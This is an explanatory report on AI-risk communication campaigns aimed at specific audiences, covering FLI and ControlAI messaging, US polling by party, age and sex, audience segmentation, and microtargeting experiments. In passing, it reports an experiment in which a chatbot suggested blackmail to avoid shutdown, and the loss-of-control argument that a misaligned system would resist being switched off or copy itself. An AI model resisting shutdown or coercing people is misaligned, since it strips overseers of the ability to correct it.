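# Communications campaigns about AI risk aimed at specific audiences: evidence on what works

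## What are audience-specific campaigns about AI risk?

Audience-specific campaigns about AI risk are organised efforts to change what a particular group thinks or does about the dangers of artificial intelligence. Nonprofits, political committees and activist groups run separate campaigns for lawmakers, conservatives, progressives, parents, young people and churchgoers, changing the argument, example, speaker and request for each audience. Most of these campaigners want governments to regulate the most advanced AI systems, and some want governments to ban them.

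Two messages from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US nonprofit that has worked on large-scale risks from technology since 2014, are examples of audience-specific campaigns. In March 2025 the Trump administration was collecting proposals for a national AI plan. Van Beek (2025), in *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan*, put the need to "protect the presidency" first among FLI's recommendations. He argued that an AI system that escaped human control, or a rival authority armed with one, could undermine executive power. His example was Reflection AI, a start-up that states on its website that its goal is to build "superintelligent autonomous systems". He asked for a moratorium on systems that might escape control and a compulsory off-switch on all advanced ones, and he urged officials to work closely with the White House Faith Office. His 20 years advising John Thune, the Republican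 leader of the Senate, were also part of the appeal.

Eleven months later, FLI launched an advertising campaign, which could cost up to $8 million, aimed at voters in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. The narrator says that "our hands built America" and that a machine "can't take pride in a hard day's work" (Hardin, 2026, *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*). The ads showed farmers in their wheat fields, carpenters at work and parents talking with their children, according to the North Carolina news site Cardinal & Pine (2026). Alongside the ads, FLI put forward Megan Garcia, who sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son's suicide. She had already testified before Congress and met Pope Leo XIV, The National (2026) reported. The campaign asked for "common-sense safety standards", a smaller request than FLI had made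 before.

Both messages come from the worry that companies are building machines to take over what people do and decide. Van Beek's submission has a section on workers whom AI might replace, and FLI's chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, told Cardinal & Pine that the risks reach from families to "the human race as a whole". But the message to the White House focused on the president losing power, while the message to voters focused on work and family. The lines that FLI quoted from the ads mention neither superintelligence nor extinction.

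Framing means presenting an issue so that one aspect of it, such as jobs or national security, stands out. Tailoring means changing the argument, wording or messenger to suit a particular audience. A campaigner who frames AI as a security problem for one group and a family problem for another is doing both. The messenger is the person or organisation the audience sees delivering the message. Van Beek has since joined a different set of messengers by signing a letter to Trump from Humans First, a conservative group, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*. A messenger who reassures one audience can put off another. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reports that before a protest against a data centre company, some progressives wrote to the organiser to object to Humans First co-hosting it.

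### What "AI risk" covers

"AI risk" covers harms that vary widely in size and certainty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review guided by more than 100 independent experts, sorts them into three groups.

The first kind of risk is malicious use. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* reports that people already use AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images. IISD, a think tank on sustainable development, adds cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. It remains uncertain how much AI raises the likelihood of biological and chemical weapons, because anyone trying to produce one still faces practical obstacles.

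AI malfunctions include everyday errors, such as invented facts, faulty code and misleading medical advice. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, no combination of current methods eliminates such failures. Malfunctions also include catastrophic failures such as loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system.

Systemic risks arise from the wide use of AI, even when every system works as intended. Researchers disagree about the effect on jobs. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* summarizes early signs that total employment may hold up while demand for entry-level creative workers falls. Heavy reliance on AI may also weaken people's critical thinking.

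Fears of human extinction mostly concern loss of control over superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than people at almost every mental task. The argument is roughly that developers cannot yet make sure a system's goals match their own, and a system with different goals would have reason to stop people from switching it off, since it could not reach those goals once off. If it also planned and acted better than people do, they might fail to stop it. In a speech reported by the law firm Pinsent Masons, a British parliamentarian described such a system as "an entity in its own right" that could improve itself, copy itself and resist shutdown.

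An extinction message tells people that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Experts dispute how likely this is and how soon it could happen. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that most experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. Several of the field's most prominent scientists, however, have publicly warned of extinction. A present-harm message concerns harms that people can already see or expect soon, such as lost jobs or chatbots that hurt children. Present-harm claims are not always better established than extinction claims. Garcia's loss has happened, but mass unemployment from AI is still a forecast.

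### From elite institutions to mass audiences

For about a decade, the people most worried about extinction from AI talked mainly to experts. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that rich donors from the technology industry spent hundreds of millions of dollars to persuade elite institutions that the danger was serious, and that the money helped place sympathetic people in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. In 2017, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) gathered industry leaders and academics at Asilomar, California, to agree on principles for governing AI. In 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4, FLI published an open letter calling for a pause in the development of more powerful systems.

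On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published the best-known product of this period, a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed as signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The statement proposed no law, and its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), explained that it was kept short because people found it hard to voice concern about the gravest risks and a short text might open up discussion. In the announcement *Statement on AI Extinction*, the organisers hoped to move the subject further into the "overton window", the range of opinions that respectable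 people can express.

The sentence has lasted among elites. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, still opens the declaration it asks members of the UK Parliament to sign with a paraphrase of it. The public response was weaker. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) credits the statement with more public and media attention than any similar effort, but reports that web searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low and searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025. Trippenbach works at the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who moved into AI safety, and the paper recommends a change of strategy that such specialists could carry out. Search figures are also a crude measure, since people can worry about AI without looking it up.

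From 2025 the campaigners sought much wider audiences. In the same month as Van Beek's submission, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) also announced a Digital Media Accelerator, which pays online creators to cover AI. Late that year FLI organised a second short statement, this time demanding a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and there was "strong public buy-in". The signatories included Prince Harry, the actor Stephen Fry, the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and five Nobel laureates, as Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported. In January 2026 FLI gathered about 90 church leaders, trade unionists, progressives and Trump supporters at a New Orleans hotel for a discreet meeting, and none of them knew beforehand who else was coming, according to the Institute for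 Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). A shared declaration of principles followed in March.

Some campaigners kept extinction as their message when they turned to the public. In November 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest groups in the field, launched an extinction campaign that it planned to show in cinemas and on the streets of New York. In *rcc's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rcc (2026) objected that the campaign's film never defines superintelligence or explains why it would kill anyone, which leaves viewers with the uncontroversial thought that extinction is bad. Another forum user replied that plenty of people already know the idea.

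### Who runs the campaigns and what they want

Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, divides American AI politics into six camps.

AI safety groups such as FLI, MIRI and ControlAI believe that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Their requests range from tests before release to prohibition, and sometimes vary within one organisation. ControlAI asks for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems" in its *Campaign Statement* for British parliamentarians, and for an international ban on superintelligence in the Canadian version. ControlAI does some of this tailoring from a template. In a German version, it changed "Canadians" to "Germans" in one sentence but left "Canada should negotiate" in the next.

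The safety camp also has an electoral arm, the nonprofit Public First Action. It has ties to three political committees, including Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans, and Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

Left-wing populists care most about who controls AI. An adviser to one of their groups, Guardrails Alliance, argues that any rule that meaningfully lowers the risk of extinction will also cut AI companies' profits, so the fight for AI safety is a fight against corporate power (themayadecline, 2026, *I was Zohran's campaign manager*). In October 2026, Guardrails Action told politicians to commit to safety regulation or face "active, mobilized opposition" (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). On the right, Humans First and its allies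 use the slogan "America First" to argue that the government should test and approve the most powerful models before release (Axios, 2026, *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release*).

AI ethics groups focus on fairness, civil rights and accountability, and spend nothing on elections. Those Gage calls pragmatists work on the wording of bills. The main opponents of all these campaigns are technology investors and executives. They fund a network of super PACs, which are committees that can spend unlimited amounts on US elections but cannot coordinate that spending with candidates. These investors and executives want one federal law to override state AI laws, and they argue that regulation protects established firms and helps China.

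### The chain from attention to law

Campaigns aimed at the public depend on a chain of effects. People notice a message, some of them come to believe that the danger is real, and some of those support a policy to address it. The issue then gains salience, which is how important people think it is compared with other issues. Some people write to a representative, protest or vote, and lawmakers respond with a law. Salience matters because politicians can safely ignore an opinion that voters hold but rarely think about. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that elites and institutions decide the outcome when the public ranks an issue low, and they expected the outcome on AI to favour the industry.

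Success at one step of a campaign, such as getting attention, does not show success at the next, such as changing beliefs. Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, posted one about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might resort to blackmail to avoid shutdown. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in the research paper, and that it then drew 10 million views. The view count does not show what viewers believed afterwards.

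Belief and policy support can be high while salience is low. Trippenbach and colleagues note that about 60% of people in various polls were concerned about losing control of AI. Yet in Seismic's own June 2025 survey of five countries, the public ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. The Future of Life Institute polled Americans on the principles in its declaration and found that 83% agreed that "Humanity must remain in control of AI". Few people would say the opposite, and agreeing doesn't commit anyone to supporting a particular law or paying for one.

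By the US midterm elections of November 2026, AI had clearly become more salient to voters. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but larger shares named other issues, including corruption and the cost of living. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the effect on the congressional results as unclear. Campaigners also cannot take credit for every rise in interest. Searches for "AI regulation" finally climbed in August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of a teenager, Adam Raine, and his family's lawsuit.

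Some campaigns address policymakers directly instead of trying to shift public opinion first. Van Beek wrote to the officials who were drafting the plan, and ControlAI briefs members of parliament in person, so public opinion polls provide little evidence of whether either approach works.

### How researchers test messages

Researchers use six main methods, which measure different links.

| Method | Example | Main weakness |
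|---|---|---|
| Poll | Ask 1,000 adults whether they support safety tests for AI | Answers cost nothing and vary with the wording; a single poll cannot show what caused an opinion |
| MaxDiff | Ask people to pick the most and least compelling of four messages, many times over | It ranks messages against each other; the winner may still persuade nobody |
| Dial test | Ask a focus group to turn a dial up or down while watching an ad | The group is small and unusually attentive, and liking a moment differs from changing one's mind |
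| Before-and-after survey | Poll Iowans before an ad campaign begins and after it ends | Other events in the same weeks may explain the change |
| Survey experiment | Show an ad to a random half of respondents, then ask everyone the same question | People must watch, answer minutes later and report opinions, not acts |
| Field experiment | Brief a random half of lawmakers, then compare how both halves vote | It is costly and hard to arrange, and the result may hold only for that time and place |

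People are most likely to over-read MaxDiff results, because the method produces a clear winner. In the Seismic test, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions, and each question showed 4 of 18 messages, so every message appeared about 3,500 times. A message that people chose as best and as worst equally often scores around zero. Trippenbach and colleagues offer the scores as evidence of "which topics truly drive action", but respondents only compared sentences. Nobody recorded their opinions before and after, or checked whether they later signed a petition.

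Random assignment lets an experiment show cause. If chance alone decides who sees an ad, the two groups should otherwise be alike on average, so the ad caused any later difference beyond what chance would produce. Researchers call that difference the persuasion effect. If 58% of viewers and 54% of non-viewers support a law, the effect is four percentage points. Small samples cannot establish an effect of that size. With 500 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about six points, and reducing it to three requires roughly 2,000 in each.

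Field experiments on lawmakers have the same sample-size problem, and researchers cannot recruit more lawmakers. The House of Commons has 650 members. Suppose a campaign briefed a random half of them, and a tenth of all members would have signed its statement anyway. Chance alone could then produce a difference of nearly five percentage points between the two halves' signing rates.

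## What do different groups already think about AI risk?

Most Americans already think AI is moving too fast. In a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

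Other surveys have compared such opinions between groups. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026, and *The gender gap in AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) compares the men's and women's answers. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 US citizens in February and March 2026. The table also includes a question Pew asked 5,023 adults in June 2025.

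| Opinion | By party | By age | By sex | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | Democrats 76%, Republicans 54% | – | – | Labow |
| AI is advancing too quickly | – | 61% to 65% in every age group | Women 68%, men 58% | Pew Research Center |
| AI will have a negative effect on society over 20 years | – | Under 30: about half; 30 and over: about 40% or fewer | Women 43%, men 36% | Pew Research Center |
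| AI is very or extremely risky for society | Democrats 49%, Republicans 47% | 18 to 25: 57%; 65 and over: 44% | Women 51%, men 45% | Eom and colleagues |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Democrats 51%, Republicans 50% | – | – | Pew Research Center |
| Worried about losing a job or hours to AI (employed people) | Democrats 50%, Republicans 32% | – | – | Annenberg Public Policy Center |

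### Party, sex, age and income

The gap between the parties depends on the question. Democrats are 22 points more likely than Republicans to say that AI is developing too fast, but members of both parties rate its risk to society almost equally. Timing may explain part of the difference, since AP-NORC asked its question about speed roughly a year after the risk survey. The words "too fast" may also suggest that someone should slow AI down. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that President Trump had opposed a slowdown because he feared that China would gain an advantage.

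Republicans and Democrats also differ over what the government should prioritize. Republicans attach more importance to economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats to limiting environmental harm. Both want it to prioritize human control and protection for workers. When asked which party they trust more to handle AI, 23% of adults choose the Democrats, 21% choose the Republicans and 39% trust neither. Only about half of each party's supporters think their party would handle it better.

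Women are more negative about AI than men on every question in the table that reports them separately. In Pew's February survey, 33% of women expected AI to affect them badly over the next 20 years and 17% expected it to affect them well, while men split almost evenly. Women are now about as likely as men to use chatbots, so a simple lack of contact is unlikely to explain the gap. However, more men than women use chatbots daily, and more men say they have heard a lot about AI.

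The pattern by age is less consistent. Adults under 30 are among the heaviest users of chatbots and the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society, yet they are no more likely than older people to tell Pew that it is advancing too quickly. In contrast, when Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charitable funders, surveyed about 5,600 US adults for its Pulse survey in early 2025, people aged 65 and over were more likely than younger people to agree that AI poses significant danger, and more opposed to speeding it up. The difference may partly reflect that people can think a technology dangerous without expecting it to spoil their own future. The oldest respondents in Pew's survey were also the most likely to say they were unsure what AI would do. Young adults' opinions have also changed since then, as Park (2026) reported in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly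 wary of AI*.

People with lower incomes worry more. Eom and colleagues found that 41% of people in households earning under $35,000 supported federal funding for AI research, against 59% of those earning $200,000 or more. In the Seismic Foundation's June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, poorer respondents were also more concerned. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that richer people see AI as part of a system that works for them, while poorer people see it as one more pressure from a system that doesn't. They base this on a separate survey of trust in institutions and did not test it. Another possible explanation is that people with few savings have more to fear from losing a job.

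### How wording changes the answer

People can think AI is moving too fast without worrying about it much. When Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried about AI's impact on their lives and on society, 37% chose "Only a little bit" and 19% "Not at all". People also see more danger to society than to themselves. In the Wisconsin survey by Eom and colleagues, 49% called AI very or extremely risky for society, but only 24% said the same about the risk to themselves.

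Poll results also depend on which answers are offered. Pew let people say they were not sure whether AI was advancing too quickly, and 16% did. AP-NORC recorded almost nobody as undecided, and larger shares than in Pew's survey called the pace about right or too slow. The share who said "too fast" was nearly the same in both surveys, so that result appears robust.

Opposition to data centres is less stable. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, a Gallup report (Jones, 2026), found that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area and 48% strongly opposed one. A few months earlier, the Annenberg survey found 49% opposed and 31% strongly opposed, with 30% choosing a neutral answer. A neutral option would mostly attract people with mild views, so it probably doesn't explain the whole gap in strong opposition. Different wording or a change in opinion between the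 surveys may also have contributed.

In an Annenberg survey, 41% of employed people said they were somewhat or very worried about AI costing them their job or some of their hours. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers told Gallup they worried that technology could make their job obsolete. Losing some hours is less serious and more likely than having a whole occupation disappear, but a campaigner could quote either figure as the share of workers who fear for their jobs.

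Wording can create a conflict that most people do not feel. Rethink Priorities asked half of one group whether they agreed with concerns about bias and privacy in AI, and the other half whether such concerns deserved attention over more speculative dangers. Average agreement was 1.4 for the first question and 1.0 for the second, on a scale from −3 to +3. People who agreed that AI poses significant danger tended to agree with whichever version they were asked. The public tends to worry about both kinds of risk, though AI safety and AI ethics groups sometimes treat their causes as rivals.

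### Support for regulation and the problem of salience

Majorities of both Democrats (77%) and Republicans (53%) said in the Annenberg survey that the government had done too little about AI, ScienceBlog reported. But Pew found in February 2026 that 67% of adults had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. About six in ten lacked confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly. A campaign for regulation therefore has to persuade people both that AI needs a law and that the law would work.

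Reported confidence in AI regulation also depends on the question. In March 2025, Pew Research Center asked Americans whether they trusted the US, the European Union and China to regulate AI effectively, and 47% had little or no trust in the US. That share is far below Pew's 2024 and 2026 results, probably because of the wording and perhaps the comparison with China.

Salience is harder to measure than support. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country, without giving them a list. In February 2026, 29% named the government or poor leadership and 20% named immigration (Gallup, *Government Still Leads as Nation's Top Problem*). By September, economic problems together drew 31% (Gallup, *Most Important Problem*). *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led voters' priorities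 shortly before the November elections.

These results are consistent with the midterm poll in which most voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. Pollsters named the issue in that poll, and voters could call several issues major. People are much less likely to mention any one issue when asked an open question. Even the cost of living, the economic problem named most often in September, drew only 13%. A concern can therefore affect many votes even if few people name it first.

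AI became more salient during 2026, but the evidence doesn't show precisely by how much. AI's low ranking in Seismic's 2025 survey can't be directly compared with its strong showing in the midterm poll, because the two used different questions and sampled different populations. On a question that Gallup repeated, fear for jobs rose seven points in a year, to 27%.

General concern hardly changed over the same period. The share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and was still 52% in June 2026, according to Park's figures. The "too fast" share was 63% in Pew's February poll and 64% in AP-NORC's September poll. The most likely explanation is that people gave more weight in 2026 to a worry they already had. A campaign that tries only to make more people worried may be targeting the part of public opinion that has changed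 least.

### Why people reject the extinction statement

Low priority is also the main reason people gave in 2023 for rejecting the Center for AI Safety's (CAIS) statement on extinction. Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes its follow-up survey, which asked a new sample to explain their answers. This time 31% disagreed. Researchers sorted their comments by theme, and one comment could fit several.

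Among those who disagreed, 36% said other priorities mattered more, and many named climate change. Another 23% denied that AI would cause extinction, and 22% said AI was not a threat yet. Nine percent said people would always control AI, 9% pointed to its benefits, and only 3% dismissed the idea as science fiction. About 7% of everyone surveyed disagreed and gave disbelief in extinction as a reason.

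The statement's comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war invites the most common objection, which is that AI is less serious than those two. Some people who objected this way may still support action on AI, and several who rejected the idea that AI could cause extinction wanted people to use it carefully. Among objectors, 43% of younger people mentioned other priorities, compared with 28% of older people, so a comparison meant to convey the scale of the danger may work especially badly with younger people.

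The "not yet" objection is probably the most outdated. One person wrote that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, could not even take down text messages reliably. AI has improved greatly since 2023, and people who judged the danger by what it could do then may have changed their minds. Others may have moved to a different objection. The 2023 shares are therefore a poor guide to how common each objection is now, though they still indicate the kinds of doubt a campaigner will meet.

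### What local officials thought

Local US officials' opinions on AI shifted quickly when it entered the news. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 524 elected officials from counties, cities and townships in spring 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and a survey of 504 a year later that asked the same questions. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, from 43% to 68% among Republicans, and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The share expecting AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%.

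ChatGPT is an obvious explanation for the change, but Hatz and colleagues could not rule out others. The Future of Life Institute's call for a pause and the extinction statement both came out in the same spring as the second survey. There was no comparison group, so campaigners cannot tell how much of the change they caused.

Republican and Democratic officials expected similar harms but differed more over what to do about them. Among all officials, 80% wanted stricter rules on data privacy, 72% wanted rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair, and 58% opposed a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone). A campaigner who has convinced a Republican official that AI is dangerous may therefore still have to persuade that official to support regulation.

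Just over half of the officials also said they were not well enough informed to make decisions about AI, while 30% said they were. This suggests that briefings could be useful, although 57% thought their local government was unlikely to make AI policy in the next few years and so had little reason to attend one. These were local US officials surveyed more than three years ago, and their answers may not apply to members of Congress, who have staff and lobbyists to inform them and face stronger pressure from their parties.

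### Dividing the public by attitude

Party, age and sex only roughly predict what a person thinks about AI. Segmentation groups people by attitudes or behaviour so that a campaign can approach each group differently. Trippenbach and colleagues describe how Seismic segmented the people it surveyed in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Each respondent saw 15 pairs of opposing statements and marked a position between the two on a sliding scale.

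The researchers first reduced the 15 answers to a smaller set of scores by principal component analysis, after rescaling them so that every question had the same average and spread. The first score is the weighted sum of the answers that captures as much of the variation between people as possible. Each later score captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while staying uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Combining the answers this way keeps five similar questions about jobs, for example, from counting five times. The first three scores captured 49% of the variation.

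A second method, a Gaussian mixture model, then sorted people into groups. It treats the population as a blend of overlapping clouds of people with similar scores. With K clouds, the density of people at a set of scores x is

p(x) = π₁N(x | μ₁, S₁) + … + π_K N(x | μ_K, S_K),

where π is the share of people in a cloud, N is a bell-shaped distribution, μ is the cloud's centre and S describes its width and shape. The model gives each person a probability of belonging to each cloud, and the researchers placed everyone in their likeliest one. They chose the number of clouds with the Bayesian Information Criterion, −2 log L + k log n, where L measures how well the model fits, k is the number of quantities it has to estimate and n is the number of respondents. Lower is better, so an extra cloud must improve the fit enough to justify its extra complexity. This gave 20 groups.

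Seismic selected five of the 20 groups because their members were more inclined to take civic action and were either more concerned about aspects of AI or thought their jobs were more exposed to it. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend two of the five in particular.

"Tech-Positive Urbanites", an estimated 20.2 million people across the five countries, are highly educated, follow the news closely, and protest more than most people. They use AI eagerly and are more willing than average to let it manage their money or mentor their children. They also fear for their jobs, which are often mid-level technical or office roles, and are twice as likely as the average respondent to say AI could soon do almost everything they do.

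"World Guardians", an estimated 31.2 million people, worry more about society than about themselves. They tend to be affluent, somewhat older and socially progressive, and they vote and sign petitions. They see their own jobs as fairly safe, but 57% worry about AI making decisions in war and 60% think there is too little AI regulation.

These groups may not be stable. The criterion that produced 20 groups measures how well they fit one survey, and only a second survey would show whether the same groups reappear. With 10,000 respondents, the groups average 500 people, or 100 per country, and a percentage based on 100 people has a margin of error of about ten points. Assigning each person to a single group also hides doubtful cases. Someone with a 30% chance of being a World Guardian and a 28% chance of belonging to another group counts fully as a World Guardian. Seismic also picked its five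 groups partly for their high scores, some of which will have been due to luck, so a second survey would probably find these groups less unusual.

Using the groups in a campaign is harder still, because a campaigner cannot ask every voter 15 questions and has to guess who belongs where from visible traits such as age, occupation and viewing habits. An advertiser can reach World Guardians through traditional television news, which they favour, but the same broadcasts reach many other people. Members of both groups may also sign a petition about AI out of a habit of signing petitions, whether or not the message is tailored to them.

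Women and poorer people were the most concerned in Seismic's survey, but the two recommended groups consist largely of educated or affluent people, who take part in politics more. A campaign that concentrates on these groups would miss many of the people who worry most about AI. It is unclear from the survey whether those people would act if asked.

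## Does tailoring a message to its audience persuade more people?

Tailoring sometimes makes a message more persuasive, but the gains are uncertain. A campaign can often do about as well by testing several messages and showing everyone the best one. Most of the evidence comes from election ads and arguments about issues such as immigration. Researchers have run far fewer tests of messages about AI risk.

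### Small and similar effects

Even professional political ads change few minds. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) report experiments from 29 weeks of the 2016 US presidential campaign. They randomly assigned 34,000 people to watch real campaign ads or a placebo ad for car insurance. Across 49 campaign ads, an ad changed opinions of a candidate by an average of 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It changed voting intentions by an average of 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance even in a study of that size.

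Democrats, Republicans and independents responded to the ads by similar amounts. So did people inside and outside the most contested states, and attack ads worked about as well as positive ones. Tailoring depends on people responding differently to the same message. If the ad that works best on Democrats also works best on Republicans, a campaigner gains little by making a second one. However, the ads' effects on opinions of candidates differed between groups in one of four statistical tests. *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), Science Advances 6(36)* corrects eight numerical mistakes but does not change that count.

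Single experiments can make persuasion look more variable than it is. Coppock and colleagues tested ads on only 1,000 or 2,000 people a week, so a few ads appeared to have large effects by chance alone, some in the wrong direction. They point out that if journals had published only those results, theorists might have invented reasons why those ads worked on those people. Some older claims about matching messages to audiences may have arisen this way.

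### What testing adds

Campaigns' own experiments give a more precise estimate of how much ads differ in persuasiveness. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments, covering 617 video ads and more than 500,000 respondents, that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns ran through the testing company Swayable in 2018 and 2020. The data included every experiment of this type that the company ran, so campaigns could not withhold unfavourable results.

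The average ad changed voting intentions by 2.3 percentage points in the 2018 races, 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race, and 1.2 points in other 2020 races. Individual ads commonly did 50% better or worse than average. If the average effect is one point, the difference is only half a point, but it could decide a close election if millions of people see the ad.

Theories of persuasion were little help in predicting which ads would work better. Research assistants coded each ad for features such as tone, emotion, use of facts and type of messenger. Hewitt and colleagues then made 39 comparisons across elections, and only one gave a consistent result. In 2020, pushier ads did more to improve opinions of candidates, though not to change votes. Past performance was a better guide. When the researchers reanalysed other studies that had tested the same policy ads twice, six months apart, the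 ads that did better the first time tended to do better the second.

In their simulations, a campaign with $1 million won about 1,600 more votes by testing its ads first than by spending everything on airing an untested one, a gain of roughly a third. A campaign with $5 million won about 15,200 more, or roughly 60%. Spending 10% to 13% of the budget on making and testing ads worked best. These figures assume that an ad that is 50% better in a survey is also 50% better on television, which nobody has properly tested. Four of the researchers have a financial interest in Swayable.

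### Direct tests of targeting

A tailored message is worth its cost only if it is more persuasive than the best single message, which a campaigner could show to everyone. Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, made this comparison for two policies, an immigration bill and a universal basic income. In the first stage, more than 23,000 people either watched one of many video ads or received only basic information about the policy. A machine-learning model was trained on their answers to predict which ads work best on people with particular traits. In the second stage, more than 5,000 new people saw either the ad the model selected for them, the best single ad, a random ad or no ad.

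MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* reports that the ads the model picked were up to 70% more persuasive than the best single ad. If the best single ad moved opinion by three points, a 70% gain would add about two more. Tailoring to one trait, such as party, was enough, and using up to four added no benefit. The gain appeared mainly on one of the two policies, and it was smaller in a second experiment, where the model also chose which policy to raise with each person.

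Two research teams had an AI system write tailored messages and found no gain from the tailoring, though other teams have reported benefits from AI-written tailoring. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 write messages on the spot for individual participants, using up to ten facts about each person, such as age and party. Some of the 8,587 participants instead received a message tailored to the wrong traits, or the best message GPT-4 could write without any facts about them. Correctly tailored messages moved opinion by about 4.8 points on average and untailored ones by 6.2, a difference that chance could explain.

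Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, reached a similar result in two experiments with preregistered hypotheses and methods. They used GPT-4 to try to change people's minds about immigration in one experiment (1,862 participants) and about teachers' political views in the classroom in the other (1,819). Some participants read either a generic argument or one adapted to their traits and beliefs. Others had a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 either argued directly or encouraged them to find their own reasons to change position. Most versions moved opinion by 2.5 to 4 points compared with a control group. The customised argument was not clearly more persuasive than the generic one, and conversations were no better.

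These experiments could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 to 2 points. If a message moved people by three points, the researchers would probably have detected a 70% gain from tailoring, but they would probably have missed a gain of a third. Argyle and colleagues also caution that they tested customisation with only one set of personal details, and that other information, or a personal bond with a human speaker, might have a larger effect.

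The results may conflict because the successful method used data on which ads worked on whom, while GPT-4 had only a description to work from. If so, a campaigner who writes a "conservative" or "youth" version from intuition is closer to the method that failed. Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, suggests a reason to distrust such intuition. Campaign staff tend to be younger, more political and more progressive than the swing voters they are trying to persuade, and they may mistake what works on themselves for what works on others.

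Other researchers have reported advantages for targeting, though against easier comparisons or with weaker measures. In *Does Microtargeting Work?*, Jacobs-Harukawa (2021) used a model to choose which of five ads attacking Joe Biden to show each voter during the 2020 election. The study compared targeted ads with randomly chosen ones, which are easier to beat than the best single ad. Targeted ads did better among voters without a party, but had no significant average effect on partisans.

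Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, found in four studies that ads were slightly more persuasive when matched to people's personalities. They estimated that good matching would persuade about 2,500 more people per 100,000 than typical matching. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found that pop-up warnings did not remove the advantage of matched ads. However, the estimate of 2,500 is based on people's ratings of how persuasive an ad was. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, note that such ratings rarely match an ad's actual effect on opinion. Rankings from MaxDiff surveys have a similar weakness.

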